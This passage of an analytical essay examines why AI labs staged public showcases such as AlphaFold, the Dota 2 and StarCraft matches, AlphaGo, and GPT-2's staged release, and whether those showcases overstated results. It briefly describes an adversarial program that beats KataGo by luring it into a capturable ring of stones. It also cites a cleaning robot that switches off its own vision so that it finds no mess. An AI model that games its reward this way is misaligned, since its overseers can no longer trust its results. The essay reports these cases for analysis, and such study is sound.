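DeepMind also had a commercial interest in AlphaFold. It had lost £470 million in 2018, and Hassabis told Kahn in November 2020 that it was considering a commercial product or partnership. He thought AlphaFold would be "hugely useful" for drug discovery and therefore for large drug companies. A year later, Alphabet founded Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company led by Hassabis, to build on AlphaFold.

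DeepMind was less generous with AlphaFold 3, which it and Isomorphic announced in May 2024. AlphaFold 3 models proteins together with other molecules, which makes it more useful for designing drugs. They published the paper without the code, which they released six months later for noncommercial use only. But commercial plans cannot fully explain AlphaFold 2, because a company that cared only about selling drugs would hardly have given its competitors the code and 200 million predictions.

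A deeper problem is that AlphaFold's benefits are weak evidence about whether DeepMind should build AGI. DeepMind's announcement ended with the hope that AI would become "one of humanity's most useful tools" for expanding scientific knowledge. But AlphaFold is a specialized program, so one could just as well conclude that society can get such benefits without taking the risks of AGI.

AlQuraishi's explanation of DeepMind's success supports this conclusion. He credited the team's talent, its resources and how DeepMind organized the work. Experienced staff worked full time on one goal with little administration, while university laboratories constantly lose students and depend on individual careers. He suggested trying the same approach on other pressing problems, perhaps in climate science. An institute could do so without any interest in AGI. DeepMind could plausibly reply that its larger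 ambition brought these people and Google's money together, but that is an argument about how to fund science rather than evidence that AGI would be safe or beneficial.

Mallaby concludes that Hassabis's goal is "scientific enlightenment, not money or power", according to the Council on Foreign Relations, though The Wire's reviewers thought Mallaby's admiration for Hassabis sometimes turned into advocacy. Even if Mallaby is right, wanting to understand the world is different from wanting to prove to the public that AI will help them. Hassabis told Mallaby that the true reason to build AI was to draw closer to "what might be called God", meaning whatever intelligence may have designed the world. In Seoul, he told Silver that solving protein folding would be "just huge" and that he was sure they could now do it, but he did not mention patients in the part of the conversation that Kahn quotes.

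## The case that showcases warned governments and the public

AlphaFold let DeepMind present AI as good news, but a lab could also use a showcase to alarm people. One company cannot slow down a whole industry. Governments can, if their officials believe there is something to worry about. This gives a lab that fears a race a reason to show them, and the argument has four steps:

1. Officials seldom act on forecasts about a technology.
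2. They are more likely to act on what they have seen it do.
3. A win at a game shows them what AI can do without hurting anyone.
4. A lab that fears AI should therefore demonstrate its progress in public, so that governments act before anyone builds something dangerous.

This is the only explanation in which the labs publicized their progress because they feared AI. If they wanted researchers, money or prestige, they did so despite their fears.

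### Musk's forecast to the governors

Musk argued for the first premise on July 15, 2017, at a meeting of the National Governors Association in Rhode Island. According to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, he said people would not know how to react to AI until they saw robots "going down the street killing people", because the danger seemed "ethereal". He said governments usually regulate an industry only after a series of disasters and years of resistance from companies, which would be too late for AI.

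He also told the governors that companies were in a race. A company without AI would lose to competitors who had it, so shareholders would keep asking for faster progress. He wanted regulators to make every company pause until the regulators were convinced it was safe to continue. But Korosec (2017) reported that he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI. He wanted the government to gain "insight" into what was going on before setting rules.

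Some of Musk's evidence came from demonstrations. He said AI could already beat people at video games and robots could learn to walk within hours, according to Rindels in *At governors' conference, Elon Musk talks of autonomous car future*. He also said he had seen the most advanced AI. Three days earlier, Sutskever had sent him a memo with a prediction that the governors had no way to check: in four years, computers might be fast enough for an overnight experiment to produce AGI, if researchers had the right algorithm.

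Even so, Governor John Hickenlooper of Colorado said he had spent more time thinking about Musk's warning than about anything else he heard that weekend, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He suggested that governors from both parties work on solutions together. His response counts against the first premise, although he had only taken an interest and had not yet acted.

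Doug Ducey of Arizona was surprised that Musk wanted regulations "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". Musk replied that the government should start by understanding AI better, and predicted that people would be "extremely afraid" once they did, according to KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors*. A demonstration might have helped with Ducey's objection by giving him something definite to judge.

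Officials also had good reasons to distrust forecasts. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the White House's National Science and Technology Council, cited a study which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin flip. It also cited a study of 95 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, most of which expected human-level AI within 20 years. Musk's critics also doubted his warnings because they thought they were mainly good for his brand. A program that won in public would at least be evidence that did not depend on trusting him.

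### Musk's warning on the night of the Dota match

Four weeks after the governors' meeting, OpenAI's program beat Dendi at the Dota 2 world championship. In posts that night (GeekWire, 2017), Musk first celebrated, calling the game "vastly more complex" than chess and Go. Then he wrote that AI posed "vastly more risk than North Korea", whose leader had just threatened a missile strike on Guam. He attached a picture with the caption "In the end the machines will win" (Segarra, 2017, *Elon Musk*).

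Musk went on to argue that governments already regulated cars, planes, food and drugs because these could endanger the public, and should regulate AI too. Someone asked how governments could regulate a program that a lone hacker might write in a garage. Musk answered that building one would take a team of the world's best AI researchers with massive computing resources. His answer made regulation sound more practical, but such a team was also roughly what he wanted OpenAI to be.

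These posts are the best evidence that showcases were meant as warnings, because Musk praised the showcase and warned the same audience about AI within hours. Eric Horvitz, a senior researcher at Microsoft, made the same connection in internal emails published by PC Gamer. He had "the feeling" that OpenAI's Dota work came from a need to show how AI could "crush humans", as part of Musk's interest in demonstrating why everyone should be concerned. He would have preferred to steer the project toward people and AI working together.

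But Horvitz was giving his impression of another organization, and his colleague Harry Shum thought Altman was imitating DeepMind. The Dota matches also continued for more than a year after Musk left OpenAI. If OpenAI had started them to spread Musk's warning, it must have had another reason to continue them.

Brockman was more optimistic that night. He said the program was a step toward systems that could learn complicated real-world tasks, "like being a surgeon". Someone who heard him and not Musk would have had more reason to look forward to AI than to fear it.

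### A planned warning or a convenient occasion?

The published emails don't show OpenAI's founders discussing which officials they wanted the match to reach or what they wanted those officials to do, as one would expect if they had planned it as a warning. Brockman's notes on planning the match with Musk, written two days before the governors' meeting, mention neither officials nor safety. After the win, Musk urged his co-founders to take the "next step", which by OpenAI's account was a for-profit company, not an approach to governments.

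The founders intended from the start to approach governments, but by letter. In June 2015, Altman wrote to Musk about a letter on regulation they had been considering. He suggested getting the new lab going first, then releasing the letter with a message that he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed for safety. He did not suggest supporting the letter with a demonstration.

In another email from July 2017, Brockman proposed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, with a "government project" as the final stage and question marks for its date. He evidently expected the government to become involved, which would require officials to take AGI seriously. But the email has limited relevance here, because he was describing who would build AGI and did not propose to warn the government about it or ask for rules.

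The published emails are only a selection, so the founders may have discussed a warning elsewhere. Musk had already voiced his concern in 2014, when he compared AI developers to people summoning demons they think they can control. He probably saw the match as a good opportunity to repeat a warning he believed in, but that does not explain why OpenAI staged it.

A lab's later explanations are even weaker evidence. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that releasing more powerful systems gradually would give the public and policymakers time to understand them and put regulation in place. OpenAI was selling such systems by then, so this reasoning suited its business. The reasoning may have been sincere, but it doesn't show what the founders had in mind when they demonstrated a Dota program on stage in 2017.

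### What the White House learned from games

The second premise is that officials respond to what they see. The White House report is a good test of this because it dates from October 2016, seven months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The White House spent much of that time consulting outsiders, through five public workshops and a request for comments that drew 161 responses.

AlphaGo made little impression on their account of the field. Their history of AI named IBM's victories at chess in 1997 and later on Jeopardy!, but not AlphaGo's. They listed "playing strategic games" as one specialized ability alongside others such as translation and image recognition. They thought AI was very unlikely to match people's general intelligence within 20 years, and concluded that fears about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". They reasoned that the government should do almost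 exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified: deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and pay for research on the longer-term ones.

The authors warned in a footnote that it was "tempting but incorrect" to see a machine solve one task and imagine that it had much broader abilities. This is a serious problem for using a game as a warning, because an official who watches a program beat a champion may reasonably conclude only that it is very good at that game.

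When officials asked how to recognize that AGI was approaching, the researchers who advised the White House suggested three kinds of milestone and did not point to games either. The first was success at broader, less structured work, such as a robot doing all the routine cleaning in a house as well as a person. The second was a single method that replaced several specialized ones. The third was transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned from one task to learn another much faster. AlphaZero partly met the second milestone when it appeared more than a year later, but DeepMind introduced it without a public match.

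Experts also disagreed about whether capable AI would be dangerous, and a match could not settle that. Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, told NPR in 2017 that people who predicted a robot takeover were projecting human traits onto machines, because the desire to dominate had nothing to do with intelligence. He could accept that AI would become far better than people at every game and still see no reason to worry.

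Papers and meetings seem to have influenced the White House more, and they reached officials without needing an audience of millions. The White House report contains a long quotation from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper about what could go wrong with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way, or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess. Dario Amodei, the paper's first author, spoke at one of the workshops. DeepMind also submitted written comments, which the report cites in its discussion of autonomous weapons.

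The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, called the White House's AI report "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), because the White House had acknowledged the debate about these risks and recommended research on them. MIRI had submitted its own comments, so it had reason to think that writing to the government was worthwhile.

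The report does contain one argument for openness. It warns that competition could make commercial labs more secretive, which would make progress harder to monitor. It recommends that companies keep the government informed, including about milestones they expect to reach soon. A lab could have warned officials in a private briefing, with a demonstration if necessary, and told its rivals much less.

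### Officials who decide to compete

The main objection to the warning argument concerns its third premise, that a demonstration is safe if the program itself is harmless. A lab can choose what to show officials, but it can't control what they conclude. Officials may take a demonstration meant as a warning as a reason to compete, in which case the showcase has drawn a government into the race.

China may be an example. On July 20, 2017, its government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Quartz reported that two unnamed professors who had advised the government on AI told The New York Times that the Go defeats had played a role. They thought Lee's loss had a profound effect on Chinese politicians and was "a sort of Sputnik moment", according to AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030*, a comparison to the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States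 in 1957. The South China Morning Post's *‘Made in China 2025’* went further, stating that Ke Jie's defeat had "spurred China" into the effort. But China had long had a policy of catching up in advanced technology, and two anonymous advisers cannot show how much the matches contributed.

The day after the plan's release, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a Times article on it, apparently the one that quoted the two professors. He wrote that the Chinese "will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and that this might be another reason for OpenAI to change course. Brockman agreed completely and mentioned a government project in his reply. Neither of them mentioned the matches. Three weeks later, OpenAI staged its own contest between a machine and a human champion. If the founders had noticed the professors' remark, they did not treat it as a reason to avoid showing their program in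 public.

The news from China also alarmed Americans. Axios covered the plan under the headline *China declares AI war with U.S*. American fears of losing an AI race to China began that year, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. If the professors were right, AlphaGo helped cause these fears through its effect on Beijing. Analysts at CNA, a research organization that advises the US Navy, had also noticed AlphaGo and put its Go victory first in a list of the major AI demonstrations of 2016.

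Sometimes a lab itself told officials to compete, so they had not always misunderstood a cautious lab. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that the story was "just being used as a sales pitch". The report makes it harder to believe that OpenAI's leaders as a group wanted governments to hear a message of caution, despite what Musk wrote on Twitter.

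But the same episode offers some support for public demonstrations. Altman's private briefing failed to convince at least one official, who had only his word for the claim and could see that he was asking for money. A win in front of thousands of people would have been much harder to dismiss. However, such a win would also have supported Altman's request for money at least as well as Musk's request for regulation.

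A government can also respond with both caution and competition. The White House report recommended safety research at home and government monitoring of AI milestones in other countries. But the two responses conflict when safety measures slow development, and governments that fear each other have no regulator above them to make them all pause.

### From demonstrations to monitoring

In June 2019, Jack Clark, whose job as OpenAI's policy director was to explain AI to officials, testified to two committees of the US House of Representatives. Four months earlier, OpenAI had warned that people could misuse its language model GPT-2. Clark spoke to one committee about faked media and to the other about AI's effects on society, and he urged the government to get better at measuring and assessing AI systems. His testimony is clearer evidence that OpenAI tried to inform officials than anything in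 the emails about Dota, though it came after most of the showcases.

Clark developed the idea with Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). By then he had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, another AI lab. Whittlestone and Clark argued that governments could not keep up with AI because they lacked information about it, and should build the capacity to track what AI systems could do and how people were using them. This would help officials notice harmful systems and important new abilities early. The White House's advisers had recommended monitoring AI milestones five years earlier, so the showcases in between had evidently not given governments the information they needed.

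The proposal shares the warning argument's first two premises, since it assumes that officials need evidence about real systems. But it supports government monitoring rather than showcases. A lab puts on a showcase when it has something impressive to publicize. Government monitors would test systems on a regular schedule and could look for weaknesses and dangers as well as successes. They would also pick the tests, so a lab could not choose a game because it would appeal to television viewers.

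In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez, Clark and colleagues at Anthropic gave officials another reason to examine AI systems directly. They pointed out that a language model's accuracy at predicting text improves smoothly as developers add compute and data, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. Small versions of GPT-3 almost never added three-digit numbers correctly, but the largest version did so about 80 percent of the time. Developers could therefore be confident that a bigger model would predict text better without knowing what it would be able to do.

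This strengthens the first premise, because if developers cannot forecast a system's abilities, officials are right not to rely on their forecasts. It supports the conclusion less, because the most worrying abilities may be ones that a lab has not yet found and so cannot demonstrate.

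## The case that showcases were staged under favorable conditions

A showcase can also mislead about the abilities a lab does demonstrate. Critics complained that the labs chose the rules, the opponent, the date and the footage. With that control, a lab can pick a version of a game that suits its program, have the program practice in private until it wins, and only then invite a famous player and the press. If the labs did this, their main motive may have been publicity, and the results reflected showmanship as well as ability.

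Some unfairness is unavoidable, however. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) identifies seven ways in which a contest between a person and a program can be uneven. For example, the program may get its information in a more convenient form, act faster, practice for far longer and never feel nervous. The person has common sense, and knows before the game starts that dragons are dangerous. The paper concludes that only a program that was practically human could compete on completely fair terms. An uneven match alone is therefore weak evidence of showmanship. A better indication is whether the lab told its audience about the program's advantages, and whether it later tested the program without them.

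### The one-on-one match against Dendi

On the night its program beat Dendi, OpenAI announced in *Dota 2* (2017) that the program could beat the world's top professionals one-on-one "under standard tournament rules". OpenAI did not mention there that the program could play only Shadow Fiend, one of the game's hundred-odd heroes, and only against another Shadow Fiend. The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan guessed this the next day in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* (2017).

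PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI* explained why the restriction helped the program. Shadow Fiend's attacks depend on exact timing and placement, which are easy for a program. The game's software also gave the program the exact distance between the heroes, which a person has to judge by eye. The program had mastered only a small part of the game, which Musk that night called vastly more complex than chess and Go.

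OpenAI (2018) later disclosed that the program also reacted in 67 milliseconds, about a quarter of the time a person typically needs. OpenAI conceded that such differences mattered most in one-on-one games, but considered the playing field "relatively equitable" because people had learned from the program and adapted to it. Dozens of professionals practiced against it in the following months. Their experience suggests that people could learn to cope with its style, but Dendi had no such preparation.

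OpenAI also knew from private games that it would probably win. Its *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists the week's results and the players' ratings.

| Date in August 2017 | Opponent | Opponent's rating | Program's wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Blitz, a former professional | 6,200 | 3–0 |
| 7 | Pajkatt | 8,500 | 2–1 |
| 7 | CC&C | 8,900 | 3–0 |
| 9 | Arteezy | 10,000 | 10–0 |
| 10 | SumaiL | 8,300 | 6–0 |
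| 11 | Dendi, on stage | 7,300 | 2–0 |

Dendi, whom OpenAI described as an "old-school crowd favorite", had a lower rating than anyone on the list except Blitz. The program had already beaten SumaiL, whom OpenAI considered the top one-on-one player, so choosing Dendi did not turn a likely loss into a win. But it made the public match more useful as entertainment than as a test. OpenAI's announcement also called the program undefeated, although Pajkatt had won a game and SumaiL had apparently won two out of three against the previous day's version.

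Three weeks earlier, Sutskever had told Musk that unconventional strategies could no longer beat the program, but members of the public soon won with them. At the championship, OpenAI let visitors try to beat the program by any means, and they played more than 1,000 games. Valve offered 50 rare costumes for Shadow Fiend as prizes, and htxt, a South African technology site, reported that winners had claimed them all by the end of the night. In one successful trick, the player lured away the program's computer-controlled soldiers until dozens were chasing that player around the map, and the program's tower eventually fell.

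OpenAI organized these games itself and published the winning tricks within five days, so it did not hide the program's weaknesses. But it described the tricks in a second, more technical post, while the first post had advertised an undefeated program.

### OpenAI Five's limited choice of heroes

Critics had more to object to in the five-player game. When OpenAI Five won its exhibition in August 2018, it read the state of the game as a list of numbers, so it knew the health of every visible unit at once, while a person has to click on units one at a time. Canaan and colleagues quote an article in Motherboard, a technology magazine, that called these advantages "basically cheating" and compared the program to a team with "programmable mice and telepathy". PC Gamer quoted one of the human players, MoonMeander, as saying "No way a human could have done that" after he saw the program receive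 a healing item at the last possible instant and use it immediately.

OpenAI replied that rendering the screen for every practice game would take thousands of GPUs. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) added in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that they wanted to study planning rather than vision. Canaan and colleagues found this kind of reason acceptable, because recognizing shapes on a screen is hardly what people admire in an expert player.

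OpenAI also slowed the program's average reaction time from 80 milliseconds in June 2018 to 217 in the final version, slightly faster than a typical person's. Even so, the AI researcher Mike Cook noticed in 2018 that, with a delay of about 200 milliseconds, the program still interrupted spells and combined attacks in ways that looked impossible for people. Cook liked the project overall, but warned that brilliance in team fights could make the program seem better at the rest of the game than it was.

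The limited choice of heroes probably mattered more than speed. Teams take turns picking heroes before a match, and some combinations work much better than others. OpenAI allowed only 18 heroes in the exhibition, which left about 11 million possible pairs of teams, few enough for the program to estimate its chance of winning with each pair. OpenAI (2018) reported that after the teams picked heroes for the first game, the program estimated its chance of winning at 95 percent, although human observers thought the sides looked even. The audience picked the program's heroes for the game it lost, and the program estimated its chance of winning at only 2.9 percent before that game began.

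OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) describes how OpenAI gave up two advantages at The International later that month. A third party picked the heroes, and each team's heroes had to share one courier, an item-delivery unit that opponents could kill. Previously, every hero had its own invulnerable courier, which kept bringing healing items so that the program could attack almost without a break. The program lost both games, one to a team ranked in the world's top 18 and the other to a group of Chinese stars. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* described how both teams also took time to trap the program's heroes in situations that the program could not get them out of.

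OpenAI blamed insufficient training and bugs rather than the new courier rule, but it had trained the program under that rule for only six days. The opponents were also much stronger than before, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

These losses count against the view that OpenAI wanted only publicity. In June, it had said that it would try to beat top professionals at the August event, the biggest in the sport, but might fail. It then removed a helpful restriction days before the event, which a lab that cared only about its image would be unlikely to do.

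OpenAI never removed the limit on heroes in Dota. When its program beat OG, the world champions, in April 2019, the teams chose from 17 of the game's 117 heroes. OpenAI (2019) had tried training with 25, but the program played the new heroes only about as well as the top 5 percent of players, which was not good enough to face professionals. OpenAI therefore had evidence that the program would have done worse at the full game.

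OG may also no longer have been the best team. In *OpenAI Finals* (2019), Irpan found that one ranking had it in 11th place at the time, but he did not think this mattered, since the program had also beaten three other professional teams in private without losing a game. OG's captain, N0tail, raised a better objection after the match. He said his team would win at least once in five more games, and "very very reliably" if they could play 50.

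OpenAI tested something close to this. Berner and colleagues acknowledged that winning one match did not prove the program could handle everything people might try, so they held four days of public games afterward. The program's 99.4 percent success rate is slightly inflated because OpenAI counted 3,140 abandoned games, out of 7,257, as wins. People left some of these right after the teams had picked their heroes. Without the abandoned games, the program still won 99 percent. Only 29 teams beat it, for a total of 42 losses. Canaan and colleagues mention that one of these teams won ten games in a row, which suggests that it had found a reliable weakness. N0tail may therefore have been right about his own team, but most players could not find such a weakness in four days.

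### AlphaStar's speed and its view of the map

DeepMind had a similar dispute over AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program. Each player in the game gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy the opponent's base. Both play at once, controlling many units but seeing only the areas near their own. AlphaStar first learned to imitate recordings of human games. DeepMind then set up a league in which hundreds of versions played each other. DeepMind gave some versions special goals, such as beating a particular rival or using a particular unit, so that the league would keep producing new strategies.

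In December 2018, AlphaStar won five games against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. DeepMind kept the results secret until a live broadcast on January 24, 2019. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) announced that the matches took place "under professional match conditions" and "without any game restrictions".

The AlphaStar showcase was misleading because the conditions favored AlphaStar. DeepMind had trained it to play on only one map, and only as Protoss, one of the game's three races, against Protoss opponents. TLO, one of the players it faced, normally plays a different race. AlphaStar could also see everything its units saw anywhere on the map, while its opponents had to move a camera to view one part at a time. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, pointed out that the two human players faced 11 different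 versions of AlphaStar in 11 games, including a live one in January. They could not learn an opponent's habits in one game and use that knowledge in the next.

The loudest complaints were about speed, which StarCraft players measure in actions per minute. DeepMind reported averages of 277 for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and suggested that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Five days later, it clarified that TLO's keyboard habits had inflated his figure and that AlphaStar sometimes had faster bursts of effective actions than either player.

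Korzekwa, who worked for the research group AI Impacts, compared the fastest five-second stretches in recordings of the MaNa games with those in 15 matches between professionals. Professionals often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute outside combat, when many of their actions were repeated keystrokes. In combat, where each click has to hit the right target, they usually peaked at 200 to 350, and he found nobody who clearly exceeded 450. AlphaStar reached almost 500 or more in every win over MaNa, with perfect accuracy.

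DeepMind limited AlphaStar to an average of 600 actions per minute over five seconds and 300 over a full minute. But because these limits were averages, AlphaStar could act slowly most of the time and save its actions for the decisive battles. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won because of its speed. He was not an expert player, and he warned that separating useful actions from useless ones was harder than many of DeepMind's critics thought.

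During the January broadcast, MaNa beat a new version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera as people do. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* stressed that AlphaStar had lost as soon as DeepMind took away one of its superhuman advantages. But the new version had also trained for only seven days, half as long as the versions that beat MaNa in December. In the league, versions with that little training lost 94 percent of their games against the December versions. MaNa had also found a tactic that made AlphaStar mismanage its army. One game cannot show which of these causes mattered most.

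DeepMind then ran a much better test in the summer of 2019, when it entered AlphaStar in ranked games on StarCraft's official server. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reported the results in Nature that October.

| | Matches shown in January 2019 | Ranked online games, summer 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| View | Whole map, except in the live game | One part at a time, through a camera |
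| Fastest bursts Korzekwa found | Over 500 actions per minute, in combat | About 380, outside combat |
| Races | Protoss only | All three |
| Maps | One | Chosen by the server |
| Opponents | Two professionals who knew they faced a program | Ranked players who did not know |
| Result | 10 wins, 1 loss | Rated above 99.8 percent of ranked players |

The new results were more modest. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the game's highest league, but Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* put it in the top 0.15 percent of about 90,000 players in the region, so over a hundred people may have been as good or better. Some opponents also found recordings of games they thought were AlphaStar's, in which it blocked the way into its own base with buildings or kept repeating a failing plan.

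Vinyals and colleagues effectively conceded the critics' main point when they wrote that StarCraft's designers had taken human limits into account, and that removing these limits "changes the nature of the game".

The favorable conditions in January were unfair to the players and also bad for the research, since AlphaStar became more interesting to study under tighter limits. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*, TLO said AlphaStar's earlier style had been "a little bit degenerate" because one perfectly executed attack could often end the game. He saw more varied strategies after DeepMind restricted its speed. In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues found that a higher speed limit made AlphaStar weaker, possibly because it spent its training perfecting its control of individual units.

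This second test also had limits. DeepMind said in its second *AlphaStar* announcement (2019) that a professional player had approved the new restrictions. But that player, TLO, had helped set them and was an author of the paper, so his approval was not independent. Vinyals and colleagues also noted that anonymous games did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would do against people who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses.

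### AlphaGo and later Go programs

Go offers a program fewer unfair advantages, because speed hardly matters and both players see the whole board. The complaint about AlphaGo's matches is that Lee Sedol could not prepare properly. AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of human games, while Lee could study only its games against Fan Hui from five months earlier, and it had improved since then. Garry Kasparov complained in 1997 that he had not seen enough of Deep Blue's games before their match. Canaan and colleagues ask whether a human player should be allowed to review many of a program's games, or even inspect its code.

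DeepMind partly fixed this problem before AlphaGo played Ke Jie in 2017. An improved version had played 60 anonymous games online, so Ke had plenty of material to study, but he still lost every game of the match. Lee's lack of preparation probably did not decide the match in Seoul either.

A short match can still miss a serious weakness, as researchers later found with KataGo, a free Go program that learned much as AlphaGo Zero did and plays far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained purely to beat KataGo. Amateurs can defeat this attacker at ordinary Go, but it gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late. The attack worked even when KataGo ran ten million search steps before each move. One of the researchers, a skilled Go player, learned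 to do it without a computer and convincingly beat several top programs.

KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by adding examples of the attack to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that this made the attack harder but did not stop it. A new attacker won 65 percent of its games against KataGo's December 2023 version. The developer added more examples, and another attacker won 56 percent against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched much longer than usual. People can easily find the right moves in the positions these attacks create.

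AlphaGo may have had a similar weakness, but DeepMind retired it long before researchers discovered the one in KataGo. Lee could hardly have found such a weakness in five games, because the researchers needed a program that practiced against KataGo repeatedly. DeepMind presumably did not know about it either, so the discovery does not suggest that DeepMind arranged the match to hide anything. It shows that a program can beat the best players in the world and still misunderstand positions that an amateur would get right.

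### The robot hand and the Rubik's Cube

A lab's choice of footage matters even more for a robot than for a game, because a video of one success does not show how often the robot fails. In July 2017, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI's robot hand could solve a Rubik's Cube in simulation and that a physical hand would do the same in September. OpenAI did not show the physical hand until October 2019.

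In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained the hand's neural networks entirely in simulation. They kept varying the simulated conditions, and made them harder as the networks improved, so that the real world would look like just another variation. The hand was still unreliable. It succeeded about 60 percent of the time when the cube needed 15 turns, and only about 20 percent of the time with the hardest scrambles, which needed 26. A standard solving program chose the turns, and the neural networks learned to carry them out.

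Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of AI companies, had already disputed DeepMind's claim that AlphaZero learned without human knowledge. He publicly objected that OpenAI had misled people by making it sound as if a neural network had learned to solve a Rubik's Cube, when it had learned only to handle one. OpenAI had a reasonable defense, because its announcement named the solving program and gave both success rates. Computers had been able to solve the cube for decades, so the real achievement was the robot hand's dexterity, and the paper's abstract presented it that way. But Marcus was right about the impression the title would make on people who read no further, and OpenAI didn't change it.

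### What the labs let go wrong

The complaints about AlphaStar's speed and Dota's missing heroes were the strongest. DeepMind changed AlphaStar in response to the first, and OpenAI's experiment with 25 heroes supports the second. The complaint that programs read data instead of looking at a screen was fair but less important, since the labs were not trying to test vision.

A lab can find unexpected failures in its program by letting strangers play thousands of games against it, accepting heroes that someone else has picked, and allowing opponents to return with new tricks. A lab that wants to impress people would avoid these tests. DeepMind and OpenAI sometimes ran such tests and sometimes avoided them, often with the same program, so publicity cannot have been their only aim. By April 2019, as OpenAI pointed out, both OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had beaten good professionals in private and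 then lost to professionals in live matches, which suggests that the labs did not stage only matches they were sure to win.

The labs tended to make their boldest claims right after a win and explain the limits later or in technical papers that fewer people read. OpenAI left out the single-hero restriction when it announced the win over Dendi, and DeepMind advertised AlphaStar's first matches as free of restrictions. The labs had little scientific reason to do this, since other researchers would soon learn the details. This makes more sense if they wanted to impress people who would see only the headline.

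Wanting to impress people does not show what the labs hoped to gain, because a dramatic win could also attract staff or money. Nearly all of OpenAI's posts about Dota ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs. Five days after the Dendi match, OpenAI was looking for engineers who had to be "intrigued by machine learning" but did not need to be experts. However, an invitation is easy to add to a post, so it does not show that OpenAI staged the match to recruit engineers.

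## GPT-2 and GPT-3: announcing a model while restricting it

On February 14, 2019, two months before its Dota program beat OG, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and said in the same post that it would not release the full version because people might misuse it. Most of the explanations for showcases partly fit this case. OpenAI warned the public and appealed to governments, but it also impressed journalists and ended the post by inviting readers to apply for jobs. Neither preventing misuse nor gaining publicity seems to have been its only goal, since it could have kept quiet about GPT-2 or let everyone use it.

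### What OpenAI showed and what it held back

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages by making it guess each word from the words before it. The model gave every possible next word a probability. The training process then adjusted the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce this error:

−log *p*

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The error is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. To produce new text, a program picks a word to which the model gives a high probability, adds it to the passage and repeats.

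GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as OpenAI's previous language model, and learned from more than ten times as much text. The method was otherwise much the same. GPT-2 gained some ability to answer questions and translate by learning to predict web pages, which contain many examples of people doing these things. OpenAI did not train it separately for either task.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), included samples of the model's output. For one sample, OpenAI gave GPT-2 two sentences about scientists who had found English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The model continued with a plausible news story that featured an invented biologist, Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz.

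OpenAI chose the samples by hand, but it was fairly open about their quality, saying that a good one usually took a few tries. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time. It sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. GPT-2 scored 70.7 percent on a test of common sense, where the previous record was 63.7 percent and people scored more than 92 percent. It was far worse than specialized programs at translating and summarizing.

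OpenAI published a technical paper and a small version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, about a twelfth the size of the full model. It withheld the larger versions, the training code and the data because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and online abuse. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right, but pointed to its Charter, where it had predicted that it would publish less as safety concerns grew.

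OpenAI also urged governments to monitor the effects and spread of AI and to measure how quickly its abilities were improving. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the post, made a similar case to Congress that June. GPT-2 is a better example than the Dota matches of a showcase that OpenAI meant as a warning, because the announcement included the request to governments.

### Nine months of staged release

In May 2019, OpenAI said it would use a *staged release*, publishing progressively larger versions of GPT-2 and studying the effects of each. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives OpenAI's account of the process. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, draws on 42 interviews and describes what other researchers did in the meantime.

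| Month in 2019 | OpenAI's release | Similar models from others |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
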